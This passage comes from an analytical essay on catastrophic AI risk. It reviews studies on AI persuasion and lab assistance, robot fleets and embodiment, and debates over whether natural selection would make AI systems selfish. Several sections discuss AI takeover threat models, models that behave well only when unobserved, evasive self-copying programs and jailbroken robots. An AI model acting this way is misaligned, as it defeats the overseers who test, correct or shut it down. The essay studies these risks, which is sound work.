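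A more persuasive machine could also win over more people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

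The advantage seems to have come from how much text the AI systems could produce quickly. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was getting things wrong.

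In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

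Both effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

This is good evidence that current systems can out-persuade professionals in writing, at least with strangers who have agreed to take part. It is much weaker evidence that they could recruit people for a catastrophe. Raising donations to a well-known charity by 15 pence is very different from getting a technician to disable a safety system, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that persuasion may work differently when the stakes are higher. How much it matters that the effect fades depends on the job. Someone who lets a stranger into a building only has to be persuaded for a minute, but if an organisation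 has to stay loyal for months, the machine would need to keep in contact with its members.

### Laboratories

If Anyone Builds It suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. It would have to persuade them to help, and they would have to be able to do the work. A lot of laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching and practising and find it hard to put into words.

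*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI instructions can make up for missing training. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups received training only in laboratory safety. The five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in.

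The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI made no detectable difference on this measure.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks. In an additional analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

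The null result is weaker than it looks because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore compatible with AI being either useless to novices or a considerable help.

The setting was also easier than reality in that participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. In other respects, the study probably understates what a machine could do now, because the models dated from mid-2025 and each participant was a beginner working alone.

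A machine that hired trained biologists would not need to teach anyone to use a pipette. Contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, already have the staff and equipment. Using one would take money, a convincing customer identity, and an order whose purpose neither staff nor screening would detect. The trial didn't test any of this, but it does show that a model that scores high on biology questions can't necessarily make an inexperienced helper competent in the lab.

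### Equipment and robots already in service

Some equipment takes commands over a network, so an AI could operate it without a helper on site. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. Acting through a network has become a more plausible route as models have improved. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI models' hacking abilities are strong enough that, days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the American government temporarily imposed export controls on it.

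But breaking into a network is different from controlling a dangerous physical process. Industrial plants often have mechanical limits, separate safety circuits, and operators who can switch to manual control. To cause a catastrophe this way, a machine would need to find equipment that can do enormous harm when controlled remotely, and finish before the operators stepped in. An attack on a power grid that engineers could reverse in a few days would be an emergency, but not a lasting loss of control.

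Robots would give a machine more general abilities. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025) that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from giving bodies to hostile AI. According to passages quoted by The Sociable, a technology news site, the worst cases involve robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run an advanced AI on board. A robot controlled from a distant data centre would be useless to the AI once somebody cut the connection.

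Few robots now meet all these conditions. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts the world's robots every year. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gives its latest total for factories. Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*, a Romanian news report, gives the IFR's first count of humanoid robots.

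| Robots worldwide in 2025 | Number | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | about 5.08 million | up 9% |
| Industrial robots installed during the year | 603,000 | up 11% |
| Professional service robots shipped | almost 250,000 | up 24% |
| Humanoid robots sold for industrial and professional use | about 7,000 | first count |

Most industrial robots are machines, such as jointed arms, that do one job in one place. Of the service robots, IFR puts 117,000 in transport and logistics, where they can move around but mainly carry goods. Humanoids come closest to RAND's description, but buyers wanted many of them to generate training data for AI models rather than to do work, and car makers testing them typically use fewer than ten. An AI that took over every humanoid in the 2025 count would control about 7,000 clumsy robots that need charging and are scattered around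 the world.

RAND expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and thinks existing good practice could reduce the danger if people applied it properly. It warns about what an attacker could do once robots are much more numerous and capable than they are now.

### Keeping the machines running

Any one of these routes, if it worked, would answer the claim about means. The claim about persistence is harder to answer, because machines are not self-sufficient until they can do all the work that keeps them running. People operate the power stations that supply computers with electricity, and people repair the grids after storms. Processors and cooling systems fail, and the replacements come from factories with long chains of suppliers.

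If people suddenly disappeared, machines would lose power long before most of their chips wore out. Backup generators last only as long as their fuel, and the grid would fail without maintenance. Even with power, the machines would gradually run short of chips. If 10% of the processors failed each year (an invented figure) and none were replaced, half would be gone in under seven years.

A machine that depended on human labor and cared about the long run would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working until robots could replace them. Attacking before then could cause the machine to shut down, so its instrumental reason to avoid shutdown is also a reason not to attack early. Greater intelligence would make this restraint more likely, because a clever machine would see that it needed electricians and other workers to keep it running.

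In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for an AI to cause human extinction. He and his colleagues examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate heating of the planet. They concluded that none of these could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult. The AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and survive without human support. It would need this last ability because the initial attack would probably leave isolated communities alive, and someone or something would have to find them.

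A machine can cause a smaller catastrophe without being able to survive without people. A machine that helps a terrorist group kill ten million people doesn't have to keep running after the attack, and one that can fully achieve its goal next week doesn't have to keep running after that. The need for maintenance deters only machines that plan ahead, have long-term goals and correctly judge how much they depend on people. It doesn't protect against faults, short-term goals or human attackers.

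A machine wouldn't need to be self-sufficient to cause a lasting loss of human control either, because people could keep doing the work it depends on. A machine that controlled money, communications and weapons could use money or threats to get engineers to keep the power stations running, as human rulers do. The engineers would have some leverage, but using it might mean cutting off their own families' electricity.

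Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI would not need to hurry once people had lost control, and could take billions of years to carry out its plans. It could therefore take control first and have people build its robots afterwards. This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines extinction as a single attack, but it assumes that the loss of control is permanent from the start. For years the machine would still depend on human workers, any of whom might help people regain control.

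### How fast robots could replace human labour

AI's dependence on people for physical work protects them only until robots can do that work. In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how that could happen in three stages, once AI can do all the thinking that people now do at work.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could make each worker about twice as productive, better management could make organisations about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers could double as people left office jobs. These gains multiply to a factor of 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years. In the second stage, robots run factories that make more robots, and the stock of robots could double about once a year with current physical technology. In the third, very small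 machines build structures almost atom by atom.

Binder reaches a similar figure with a different method. He uses standard data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

Small differences in doubling time have large effects. One million robots that could do general physical work would become about a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, but about ten million if it doubled every three years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output now doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types. Installations of factory robots are growing much more slowly. CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global* reports the federation's forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029, up from 603,000 in 2025. At that rate, installations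 would double in nine to ten years.

One bottleneck Epoch AI identifies is the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, forceful movement. The supply currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, but new factories take time to build. Demand is forecast to exceed the current limit by 2030. Bank of America expects deliveries of 90,000 humanoids this year and 1.2 million by 2030, Antena 3 reports.

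The estimates of a yearly doubling assume an economy in which AI already does all the cognitive work and robots can do all the physical work. Present robots are a long way from that. Andrew Philippides, a professor of bio-robotics at the University of Sussex, told FARSIGHT, a futures magazine, that robots still lack a humanlike sense of touch for handling objects, and that someone once summed up the field's problem to him as "batteries, batteries, batteries". Robots also break down in ways that software doesn't, which slows testing and improvement.

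On the other hand, this path doesn't require a plot. Companies would build robots to save money, and human workers would assemble the first ones for pay. If Anyone Builds It adds that the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots will already be there for it to take over. A machine that waited and behaved well might get the means to do without people through ordinary business. How long it had to wait would depend on gears, batteries and factories as well as on its intelligence.

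### What bodies add

The embodiment account is most defensible as a claim that bodies increase the risk of catastrophe. When a machine acts through people, each of them can refuse, delay or warn somebody, and using robots for the same work removes that check.

The effect is greatest with weapons. A general who wants to massacre a city needs thousands of soldiers to obey him, and some may refuse or turn on him. With 100,000 autonomous drones, he would need only working software and a single order. The number of people a regime can kill would depend on how many machines it owns rather than how many people it can find who are willing to kill. A swarm that chooses its own targets can also repeat an error across many drones before a human commander notices it.

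Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) note in *Embodied AI* that armed forces have already deployed AI-controlled drones with lethal intent. They thought highly autonomous warfare was distinctly possible, although fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat at the time. Their paper deals mainly with civilian machines and sorts the risks into four groups. Physical risks cover deliberate and accidental injury. Informational risks include surveillance by machines that carry cameras and microphones from room to room. Economic risks include lost jobs, inequality and concentrated power, and social risks include discrimination, unclear legal responsibility and unhealthy attachments to robots.

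Most of these harms fall well short of a catastrophe, but deliberate misuse and concentrated power could grow into one. Robots that run on language models can be jailbroken like the models themselves, meaning that a user can word a request so that the model ignores its safety training. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this to make a robot run into people or set off explosives. Power could become concentrated because employers who own capable robots need workers less, and so have less reason to respond to what workers want. Perlo and colleagues also mention that robots could be used in a coup.

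Bodies also make it harder to prevent accidents. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual safeguards for language models filter text. An instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told to put down a full glass and may put it on a tilted table. False signals can also mislead a robot's sensors about where it is or what is in front of it. Its momentum may turn a small mistake into an injury before anything corrects it, and nobody can undo a collision the way an operator can delete a chatbot's bad answer.

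One robot's mistake harms only the people near it. A catastrophe would require many machines to fail together. Feng and colleagues describe how this could happen. Fleets of robots often share models and software updates through the same remote servers, so a faulty or malicious update could reach every machine in the fleet. The damage would depend on the number of machines and what they could do. An update that ruined 7,000 humanoids would be mostly a commercial problem, but one that turned a few hundred thousand armed drones on their own side could be a catastrophe.

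### Would a body make a machine safer?

Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont who helped to develop robots made of living cells, holds nearly the opposite view. He told FARSIGHT that "without embodiment, AI is unsafe". He thinks that an agent learns about cause and effect by pushing against the world and having the world push back, and that a system that has only read text will reach wrong conclusions. He also says that a machine without a body has no "skin in the game", and he thinks a machine that doesn't realise it may be at risk is dangerous.

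The argument from understanding is plausible for accidents. A robot that has dropped many glasses may be better at predicting when the next one will fall. But the benefit comes from acting and seeing the results, which a system could also do with a virtual body in a simulation. FARSIGHT describes Meta's AI Habitat, a simulated world in which systems practise tasks such as opening doors. Simulations get a lot of physics wrong, so practice in the real world may still be better. Either way, understanding cause and effect better also makes a machine with a harmful goal better at doing harm.

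A bigger problem with the argument from stakes is that a machine can have a body and still have nothing at stake, like a drone that explodes when it hits its target. Someone would also have to make the machine value its body, which would give it a reason to stop people from switching it off or taking it apart. Omohundro and Bostrom worried that machines would acquire such a reason as a means to other goals, whereas Bongard's proposal seems to build it in deliberately.

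His view still has some merit. People who fear injury are usually more careful, and others can deter them with threats. A machine that wanted to protect its body might likewise avoid reckless acts and give way to people who could damage it. But this would work only if the body were hard to replace. A program that could copy itself to another robot, or run in a data centre, would lose little if one body were destroyed, and robots in connected fleets are becoming replaceable in this way.

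A forum post, *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, suggests a different benefit, that a body limits a machine's reach. A system confined to a single robot can't act in a thousand places at once. This too depends on the system being unable to leave the robot. The safety comes from confinement, and a locked computer with no arms would be at least as confined.

The available evidence doesn't favour Bongard's claim, but it doesn't test it well either. People can still jailbreak language models after engineers connect them to robots, and Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Bongard could answer that most of these machines learned without bodies and got them afterwards, so they never acquired a sense of their own fragility. A fairer test would train two similar systems, one through a body that can be damaged and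 one without, and compare how often each puts people at risk. Bongard doesn't think a body would be enough. He favours "the breakneck development" of embodied AI partly so that people can see how frightening it is and put the right checks in place.

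## Does natural selection act on AI systems, and would it make them selfish?

Engineers who followed Bongard's proposal would have to give a machine a reason to protect itself. If natural selection acts on machines, nobody has to do this on purpose, because those that happen to avoid removal will remain. Boudry doubts that advanced AI would have lasting drives, but even he makes an exception for machines that evolve without human supervision.

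How much that exception matters depends on how AI systems spread. Since 2023, a few AI researchers, biologists and philosophers have argued about this, mostly in reply to one another. All of them think programs copying themselves for many generations outside human control would be dangerous, but they disagree about how closely today's AI development resembles that situation.

### Hendrycks's argument

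In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

To support the premise about AI development, Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He expects AI agents to vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. Each generation will resemble the last because developers reuse code and training data and imitate designs that work. Some agents will also spread more than others because people prefer more accurate, efficient or adaptable ones. Hendrycks thinks inheritance requires only resemblance between generations, not a parent that produces offspring. For example, the Google Chrome browser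 did so well that Microsoft retired Internet Explorer and built its replacement on the technology behind Chrome.

The premise about selfishness comes from animal behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would not last long, since its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to.

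He argues that similar pressures could act on AI, spreading traits even if nobody wants them. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes make money where the law-abiding one can't. If the profits exceed the fines, other companies will copy it. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while another is so tied into a company's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to still be in use in ten years. Sycophancy could spread in the same way, because people may prefer a system that tells them what they expect to hear.

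These examples show how harmful traits could help AI systems spread, but not how often they would. Usefulness also helps a system spread, as Hendrycks says, and a company whose agents break the law may lose customers. His definition of selfishness is also too broad to establish a catastrophic risk, since he says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. Selfish AI in that sense is already common, and it isn't catastrophic. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents that protect themselves and gather power against people's wishes, which is harder to establish.

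Hendrycks also describes how AI systems have become harder to understand. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself, is much harder to follow. Large language models then developed abilities that nobody had planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. At each step, developers gave up some understanding in return for performance. This history is decent evidence that competition has favoured performance over transparency, but it is not evidence of growing selfishness, since AlphaZero is no more inclined than Deep Blue to resist being switched off.

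### What would be evolving?

"AI system" can mean several things, which people copy and change in different ways. A fine-tune is a copy of a model that someone has trained further on extra data. A prompt is a text instruction to a model. An agent template is a ready-made bundle of instructions, tools and code that turns a language model into an agent.

| What spreads | How variants arise | What the next generation inherits | What decides which variants spread |
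|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Engineers change the design, data or training | Code, data, methods and sometimes parameters | The developer's tests and release decisions, then customers |
| Fine-tunes of openly released models | Users train copies further or merge them | The original's parameters, partly changed | Downloads, test scores and users' tastes |
| Prompts | People or language models rewrite them | The wording | Test results and sharing among users |
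| Agent templates | People, or the agents themselves, edit the instructions, tools, memory and code | The edited files | Adoption by users and, for agents that can start new copies, staying in operation |

Lewontin's conditions can hold in each row, but people make most of the decisions about model versions and fewer of those about agents. A developer releases a handful of major models each year, after months of testing. Anyone can edit an agent template in an afternoon, and some agents can do it themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore suggest examining the whole system around a model. They would ask whether the system can start new copies, whether its changes persist, how variants arise, what selects among them, and what the system can reach, such as cloud computers or robots. They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites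 its own prompt, skills and memory while running. This is only learning when one agent does it, but it would become evolution if the rewritten versions multiplied at different rates.

Copying errors are unlikely to supply much of the variation. Computers usually copy files exactly, and most computer viruses spread without changing. The variants in the table come from people or programs that edit the system, often with some idea of what the edit will do.

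Training differs from all of these. Language models learn mainly by gradient descent, in which a program measures a model's error and calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and its error is (w − 3)². At w = 1 the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameter moves to 1.4. The next step takes it to 1.72, and it continues towards 3. Only one model exists throughout, and it leaves no offspring. Natural selection would instead start with many models with different values of w, and those closer to 3 would leave more copies.

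Both processes could end at 3, but they select for different things. Under natural selection, any trait that leaves more surviving copies will spread, including the ability to hide from whoever deletes them. Under gradient descent, a change stays only if it reduces the error that the developers chose to measure. A change that made the model harder to delete would not be kept for that reason. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, rather than on whole systems that face pressure to survive.

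Gradient descent can still produce unwanted goals if developers measure the wrong thing, but that risk falls under the intelligence account. Natural selection, if it acts on AI at all, mostly acts outside training runs, when people choose which finished systems to keep, copy and modify, or when some systems manage to copy themselves.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions. They argue that we can infer little from this about what AI will be like, because some evolving populations are much more Darwinian than others. To compare populations, they use the "Darwinian space" of the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. Its dimensions include how accurately individuals reproduce, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes in those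 features make small differences to success. Empires are a marginal case, since some grow faster than others but there is no clear moment at which an empire reproduces.

Boudry and Friederich see several differences between AI and the standard cases of natural selection. Most animals inherit from one or two parents, while AI developers borrow from many earlier systems, including their rivals'. Evolution in nature mostly makes small changes, but engineers can replace a whole design. Above all, engineers have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which results to keep.

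Only the last of these is much evidence that AI would be safe. Bacteria swap genes with their neighbours and still evolve resistance to antibiotics, so borrowing doesn't prevent natural selection. It complicates the family tree of AI systems, but a harmful trait could also spread faster if developers could copy it from anyone. The size of each change doesn't determine whether it will be good for people either. The case for optimism therefore depends on foresight, and especially on who decides which systems reproduce.

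Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Current AI models are much more thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself.

When people control reproduction, the outcome depends on what they want. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, which made many breeds meek and obedient. The dogs met Lewontin's three conditions, since they varied, passed on their traits and left different numbers of puppies, but they became the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks treats natural and artificial selection alike because the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that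 the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves. They object that he uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI will evolve, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits.

The mathematics supports this criticism. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next, to show that evolution doesn't require biology. It can be written as

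Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / w̄.

Here z measures a trait, such as how strongly a system resists shutdown, w is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems that resist more also leave more copies. The other term, E(w × Δz), covers changes in the trait between a system and its copies, such as those made when engineers retrain the copies. Either term can be positive or negative. If people delete the systems that resist, the covariance is negative, which lowers average resistance. Showing that the equation applies to AI therefore doesn't show which way AI will evolve.

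Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Such systems would be dangerous because of what their makers wanted. The armed drones in the embodiment account would be an example.

### Would competition among companies undo domestication?

Companies don't choose traits as freely as a dog breeder does, because their products have to sell. Hendrycks thinks competition will lead them to adopt the most effective agents, even if those agents are deceptive and seek power. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records because passengers avoid those that seem unsafe. The 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements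 contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

These cases refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous. It is less clear how well they apply to AI. A plane crash is public, its cause can usually be found, and the airline pays a large part of the cost. Buyers would have trouble avoiding a harmful trait in an AI system if it appeared rarely, showed up years later or mostly hurt people who weren't customers.

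Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few known ways for a reactor to fail, while general-purpose AI can go wrong in far more ways than anyone can list. Engineers also understand aircraft and reactors much better than neural networks. They answer that wide use brings many kinds of testing, and that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Their own example shows the limits of this answer, because potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by unknowingly reactivating a dormant gene. Those potatoes could have killed people even though nobody had selected for poison and the plants had no selfish traits.

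A more serious problem for domestication is that an AI system might understand the selection process and hide the traits its developers would reject. Boudry and Friederich say this threatens to make the argument circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. Evolution could produce such deception only if it built up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

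Their reply works against an argument that relies on selection alone, but the motive could come from somewhere else. If instrumental convergence is right, a system with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to pass its tests, and selection would only have to preserve what training had already produced. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 candidate models disobey openly and 50 disobey only when they think nobody is watching. Tests reject 90% of the open cases and 10% of the hidden ones, leaving 50 and 45. The tests remove most of the bad models, but the hidden cases go from 9% of the bad models to 47%. Boudry and Friederich would say that this scenario isn't Darwinian, but they set instrumental convergence aside as outside the scope of their paper, so their argument doesn't rule it out.

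### How an evasive program could spread or die out

A simple calculation shows how much depends on human control. Suppose a program exists in two versions, and an evasive version makes up 1% of the copies. In each generation, it leaves 5% more copies than the ordinary version. There is one evasive copy for every 99 ordinary ones at the start, so after t generations the ratio is

(1/99) × 1.05^t.

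The evasive version reaches half the population when this ratio equals 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. After another 94, it makes up 99%, even though its advantage would be hard to notice in any one generation.

If people find and delete a tenth of the evasive copies in each generation, and no other copies, the evasive version's growth relative to the ordinary one falls from 1.05 to 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. The evasive version then declines, and after about 41 generations it makes up less than 0.1% of the population. Deleting anything above 4.8% of the evasive copies in each generation is enough to make it decline, because 1.05 × (1 − 0.048) is just under 1. If the evasive version had a 50% advantage, people would need to delete more than a third.

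How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. If a company releases two models a year, 94 generations would take 47 years, which leaves plenty of time to notice a problem. A program that copies itself every hour would go through the same number in about four days. Hendrycks likewise says that the number of generations matters, rather than the number of years.

The calculation assumes that detection stays equally good. If a new version appeared that people caught only 4% of the time, it would grow by about 0.8% per generation (1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008) despite the deletions. The calculation also leaves out luck, which could wipe out a variant that began as a single copy. Both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether people will continue to control which copies survive, as in the case with deletions, or whether AI is moving towards the case without deletions.

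### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two kinds of AI evolution in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, which is what Boudry and Friederich mean by domestication. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Systems that have escaped into such an environment are feral, like escaped farm animals. Müller and colleagues say that selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios, as it has in experiments with simple digital organisms.

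In a passage from the article quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they also suggest that the point at which AI becomes complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity may be "a more critical milestone" than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. If they are right, a regulator who only measured how well models reason could miss a much less capable system that had begun to reproduce on its own.

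That advice makes sense if an ecosystem scenario is realistic. While people control reproduction, a system's capacity to evolve is mostly something they can use for their own purposes. The disagreement with Boudry is therefore about whether current practices are already weakening that control.

### Are many users breeders or an ecology?

Müller and colleagues say that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Many companies release models that anyone can download, and these are cheap to copy and change. Users, hobbyists and competitors then select for different things. In another passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for obedience, a platform may favour systems that keep people engaged, and criminals may favour systems that get past filters.

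Boudry answers that decentralised breeding is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and owners produced medieval crops and most dog breeds without a central programme, often without much thought and with different aims. He thinks that having many selectors with different tastes makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If criminals breed systems for attack, the harm comes from what the criminals want, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from companies that designed them to be addictive.

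Boudry is right that having many selectors doesn't make selection blind. But selection by people and selection that nobody intends can happen together. In rice paddies, farmers pulled up barnyard grass when they could tell it from rice. They missed the plants that looked most like rice, so over many generations their weeding made the grass resemble the crop and harder to find, even though every farmer wanted to get rid of it.

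Users therefore act as breeders of a trait only if they notice it and control which copies survive. People who choose an agent template because it writes good reports are breeding it for its reports. But if the template also restarts itself after somebody closes it, and users don't notice, that trait can spread without anyone selecting for it.

Decentralisation also matters because control can fail in some places while working in others. Suppose that on 95% of computers, people delete a tenth of the evasive copies in each generation, as in the calculation above, but nobody checks the other 5%. On average, people delete 9.5% of the evasive copies, well above the 4.8% needed to make them decline. But if the unchecked computers form a separate population, the evasive version will still take over there, reaching half the copies after 94 generations. It could then keep spreading to the rest. A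 single developer that controlled every copy wouldn't leave some computers unchecked, so decentralisation gives blind selection more room to act, even if most users select against evasion.

Bad breeders can also prepare the way for blind selection. For example, a criminal who selects programs for avoiding detection gives them traits that would help them survive without him. Selecting for obedience might instead make programs less able to survive on their own. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive in nature, yet many domesticated species have gone feral anyway. An AI system bred to wait for instructions would at first be poorly suited to surviving on its own, but one bred to work for weeks without supervision would be better suited.

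### Does breeding for capability erode control?

Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them, but Müller and colleagues think this precedent is misleading for AI because farmers mostly selected for traits that made no difference to control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and a system that plans and programs better may also be better at deceiving people or getting round restrictions. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the article, selecting for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to escape control.

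Boudry replies that people have been selecting chess programs for cognitive capacity for decades. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster, and they are no harder to control. He thinks only a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection could give them a desire to dominate.

Skill at chess is a poor test because, like a higher milk yield, it wouldn't help with an escape. A language model's ability to find security flaws is different, because it is useful to a software company but could also help the model break out of a restricted computer. Boudry still has a good point about motive, since a greater ability to escape would make an escape more likely only if something pushed the system to try, and selecting for capability doesn't obviously create that motive. Müller and colleagues therefore have a strong argument that breeding for capability weakens the breeder's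 control, but a weaker one that it makes AI selfish.

Developers select for obedience as well as capability. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has led companies to improve alignment (how well a model does what people want) and that newer models score better on alignment tests. Companies retrain models that behave badly, so bad behaviour should become less common over successive releases.

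In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that such tests will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that developers judge a complex system by its behaviour, which makes it hard to rule out rare but catastrophic failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is harder to arrange if the model can tell the two apart.

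Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says that breeders have worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing anything about genes. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a dog can't work out what the breeder is testing for, as an AI system might. And if a breeder misjudges one dog, that dog may bite somebody, while a fault in a popular model is present in every copy.

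### Is the Darwin Gödel Machine a step towards open evolution?

The most concrete disagreement is about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. The system picks an agent from its archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Agents that do well can become the parents of further versions. Since modifying an agent is a programming task, an agent that becomes better at programming may also become better at producing its successors. Müller and colleagues give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of AI development "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario.

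Boudry disagrees because people chose the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores its agents on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a collection of coding challenges, and these scores largely determine which agents have offspring. No agent reproduces outside the experiment or has escaped the criteria the researchers set. On this description, the system is a breeder scenario.

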